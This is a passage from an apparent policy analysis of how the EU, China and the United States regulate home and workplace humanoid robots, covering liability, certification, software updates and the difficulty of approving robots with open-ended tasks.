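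Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They also presume one if the claimant shows the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the Machinery Regulation could therefore help someone win compensation even if no regulator had acted. The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Data protection law, not the directive, covers an invasion of privacy by itself, such as a robot filming a family.

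A robot's records may be less useful to an injured person than they seem. The Machinery Regulation requires the record of safety decisions to be kept for only one year, and "exclusively" to show compliance to an authority that asks for it. An injured person generally has three years to sue, so the maker may have deleted the record by the time a court orders disclosure. The maker might also argue that the record was never meant for private lawsuits. The mismatch with the time allowed for lawsuits seems more serious than the contradiction Perlo and colleagues see between the one-year period and the AI Act's minimum of six months, because a maker that keeps its records for a year satisfies both.

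### China's standards system

China published a national standards system for humanoids and embodied AI in 2026. Its six parts cover:

- common foundations, such as terms and test methods;
- brain-like and intelligent computing;
- limbs and components;
- complete machines and systems;
- applications;
- safety and ethics.

The system therefore covers body, software and use in a single plan, which the EU's separate laws do not. But it is a framework for writing standards, as Liu notes, and does not itself approve robots or forbid their sale. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards, labelled GB, from recommended ones, labelled GB/T. Most technical standards for robots are recommended, although a public buyer can require one in a contract. The ethics standard that the industry ministry has proposed for humanoids, however, would be mandatory.

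Liu mainly criticizes the system for not requiring regular reports on where companies use robots or how the robots affect work. Officials could therefore have detailed standards for a robot's joints without knowing how many such robots work in nursing homes.

### Workplaces and homes in the United States

The United States has no general system for approving robots before sale, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots. OSHA applies general rules, such as those on guarding dangerous machinery and disconnecting power during maintenance, and requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The American version of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, is voluntary, but OSHA can cite it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. These duties fall mainly on the employer, who may know much less about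 the robot's software than its maker does.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission is the main regulator of robots in homes. A company can usually start selling a household robot without the commission's approval. If the company learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must report the defect within 24 hours, and the commission can then seek a recall. The commission can also write mandatory standards, but the law requires it to rely on voluntary ones if they reduce the risk enough and most makers follow them.

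This system can respond to a robot hand that crushes fingers, because the injuries look alike and point to the same part. It is less suited to a robot that makes a different mistake in every house. A scald in one city and a poisoning in another might look unrelated, even if the same model caused both.

Medical devices get much closer scrutiny. A robot sold to treat patients may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. The FDA can handle updates through a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and which results would be acceptable. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

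### Certification and responsibility

Perlo and colleagues borrow several recommendations from the regulation of driverless cars. One model is AV STEP, a proposed American programme in which makers would disclose how they used simulation in training, where the vehicle is meant to operate and how people oversee it. The same disclosures would be useful for a hospital robot. Perlo and colleagues also suggest auditing makers and requiring robots to identify themselves remotely, as drones do. A stricter government could approve only robots with a quantitative proof of safety, but such proofs are still a research topic and seem a long way off for something as varied as housework.

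They also want standards to require a "black box" that records what the robot sensed in the minutes before an accident and, if possible, its reasoning. They acknowledge that such a recorder would give attackers another store of private data to steal.

Perlo and colleagues want the law to settle in advance who is liable when no person is in control. In Germany, the "keeper" of a highly automated car, a role much like that of its owner, is strictly liable for injuries the car causes. They object that this overlooks the manufacturer, the operator and whoever updated the software. They prefer Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes an authorised company, typically the manufacturer, legally responsible while the car drives itself.

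A similar rule would work well for a home robot whose maker controls every update, because the family cannot practically check the software. It would work less well if the owner installed another company's model. The law could then make that company responsible, but only if it is large enough or insured well enough to pay.

### One home humanoid, before and after an update

Suppose that in March 2027 a company wants to sell German households a 45 kg humanoid that fetches things, folds laundry and loads the dishwasher. The company first has to find out whether the Machinery Regulation applies, because the regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. Those rules contain much less about machines that move around by themselves. The EU listed a standard for personal-care robots under the older machinery directive, which suggests that a humanoid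 would count as machinery, but the maker of a robot that only does chores might argue otherwise.

If the Machinery Regulation applies, the company assesses the robot's intended chores and likely misuses, such as a child climbing on it or an owner asking it to help someone out of the bath. The company makes the limbs light, covers the joints and adds a safety-rated speed limit. It also programs the robot to refuse to lift people and supplies the essential safety information on paper, as the regulation requires for products used by non-professionals.

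The company trained the balancing network before selling the robot, and the network doesn't learn afterwards. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", the company can assess the whole robot on its own. On the broad reading, a notified body has to examine the balancing system, because the robot needs it to stop safely. In either case, the company then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and keeps the technical documents for at least ten years.

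In September 2028, the company sends out an update that teaches the robot to cook and replaces its balancing network. The table compares this update with one from an unrelated software company.

| Duty | Update planned by the maker | Unplanned update by another company |
|---|---|---|
| Assess robots already sold again | Not automatically | Yes, if it is a "substantial modification" |
| Tell the notified body, if one approved the original | Yes, if the change may affect compliance | The other company needs its own assessment if it counts as the manufacturer |
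| Keep a record of new safety software for five years | Yes | Yes, if it counts as the manufacturer |
| Fix or recall robots that don't comply | Yes | Yes, if it counts as the manufacturer |
| Pay for harm from a defective update | Yes | Yes |

The weakest point in these rules is the definition of "substantial modification", which covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. An update that lets a home robot cook adds burns, knives and fire to its hazards, but if the manufacturer planned the update, it doesn't automatically require a new assessment of robots already in people's homes.

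The maker can't ignore the new hazards entirely. Robots built after the update must comply with their new design, and the maker must act if it has reason to believe that robots already sold don't comply. If the maker planned the update before the first sale, a regulator could ask why the original risk assessment left out cooking. But the maker might have planned only for "new household skills", which is too vague for anyone to assess. The FDA's method would be stricter because the maker would have to specify the change and the tests in advance.

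The other company's update may also fall outside the rules. A change is substantial only if it creates or increases a risk in a way that requires either new guards or protective devices together with a change to the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. A cooking program could make burns more likely without requiring any of these. The regulation also doesn't treat owners as manufacturers if they make a substantial modification themselves for private use.

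It is also unclear whether the robot would have to meet the new AI requirements, which should be in force by then. Under the AI Act, a system on the market before the Act's duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Commission's additions to the Machinery Regulation could include a similar rule. If they do, the new balancing network could end the exemption, provided it counts as high-risk.

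### Robots without a fixed list of uses

Approval of the whole machine works best for a robot with a known job. If a warehouse robot moves boxes between the same shelves and conveyor every day, an assessor can walk the route, measure the loads and train the staff. The Machinery Regulation is written for this kind of robot, since it defines machinery as parts joined "for a specific application". A home humanoid that takes spoken instructions has no fixed list of jobs. Its maker could declare a narrow use and make the robot refuse everything else, but customers would lose much of what they paid for. Or the maker could declare the use to be "household tasks", which is too broad for any assessor to examine in full.

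One compromise is to approve tasks in groups. A robot could start with chores that involve no heat, blades or chemicals. The maker would unlock cooking after further tests, and physical care of people after stricter ones. This would let companies sell useful robots early and tie each new approval to a real change in danger. But the groups would not fully separate the dangers, since a robot that only does laundry can still leave bleach where a child can reach it.

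Testing each task would be expensive, but perhaps not prohibitively. Suppose a regulator wanted 30,000 actions without a dangerous mistake in each of 50 chores, in ten types of home, with and without a dummy standing in for a child. That makes 1,000 combinations and 30 million actions. If each robot did 10,000 actions a day, 100 robots would need 30 days. A company could afford this once or twice a year, but if it released a major update every month, it would be testing all the time.

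Standards are slower still. ISO's standard for robots that balance is not due until about May 2028 and will not cover homes. Perlo and colleagues want the industry to fill such gaps with its own standards, because robot makers know the technology and can revise their rules faster than an international committee. But these companies would be writing the rules for their own products, which is a good reason not to let their standards replace independent approval. The EU has a partial safeguard, because the Commission must assess a harmonised standard before makers who follow it are legally presumed to comply.

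Approving each type of robot separately can also miss dangers that come from the whole fleet. Liu points out that the company that controls a robot's AI model or cloud service may be far removed from where harm occurs, which makes it hard to assign responsibility through laws designed for a single company or product. If ten makers build approved robots around the same AI model, one faulty update could affect all ten makers' robots at once, even if each maker had assessed its own robot properly. Liu proposes rules that assign responsibility to whichever company controls each part of the system. In this example, the AI model's developer would have a separate duty to test its updates and release them in stages, whatever robots they run on.
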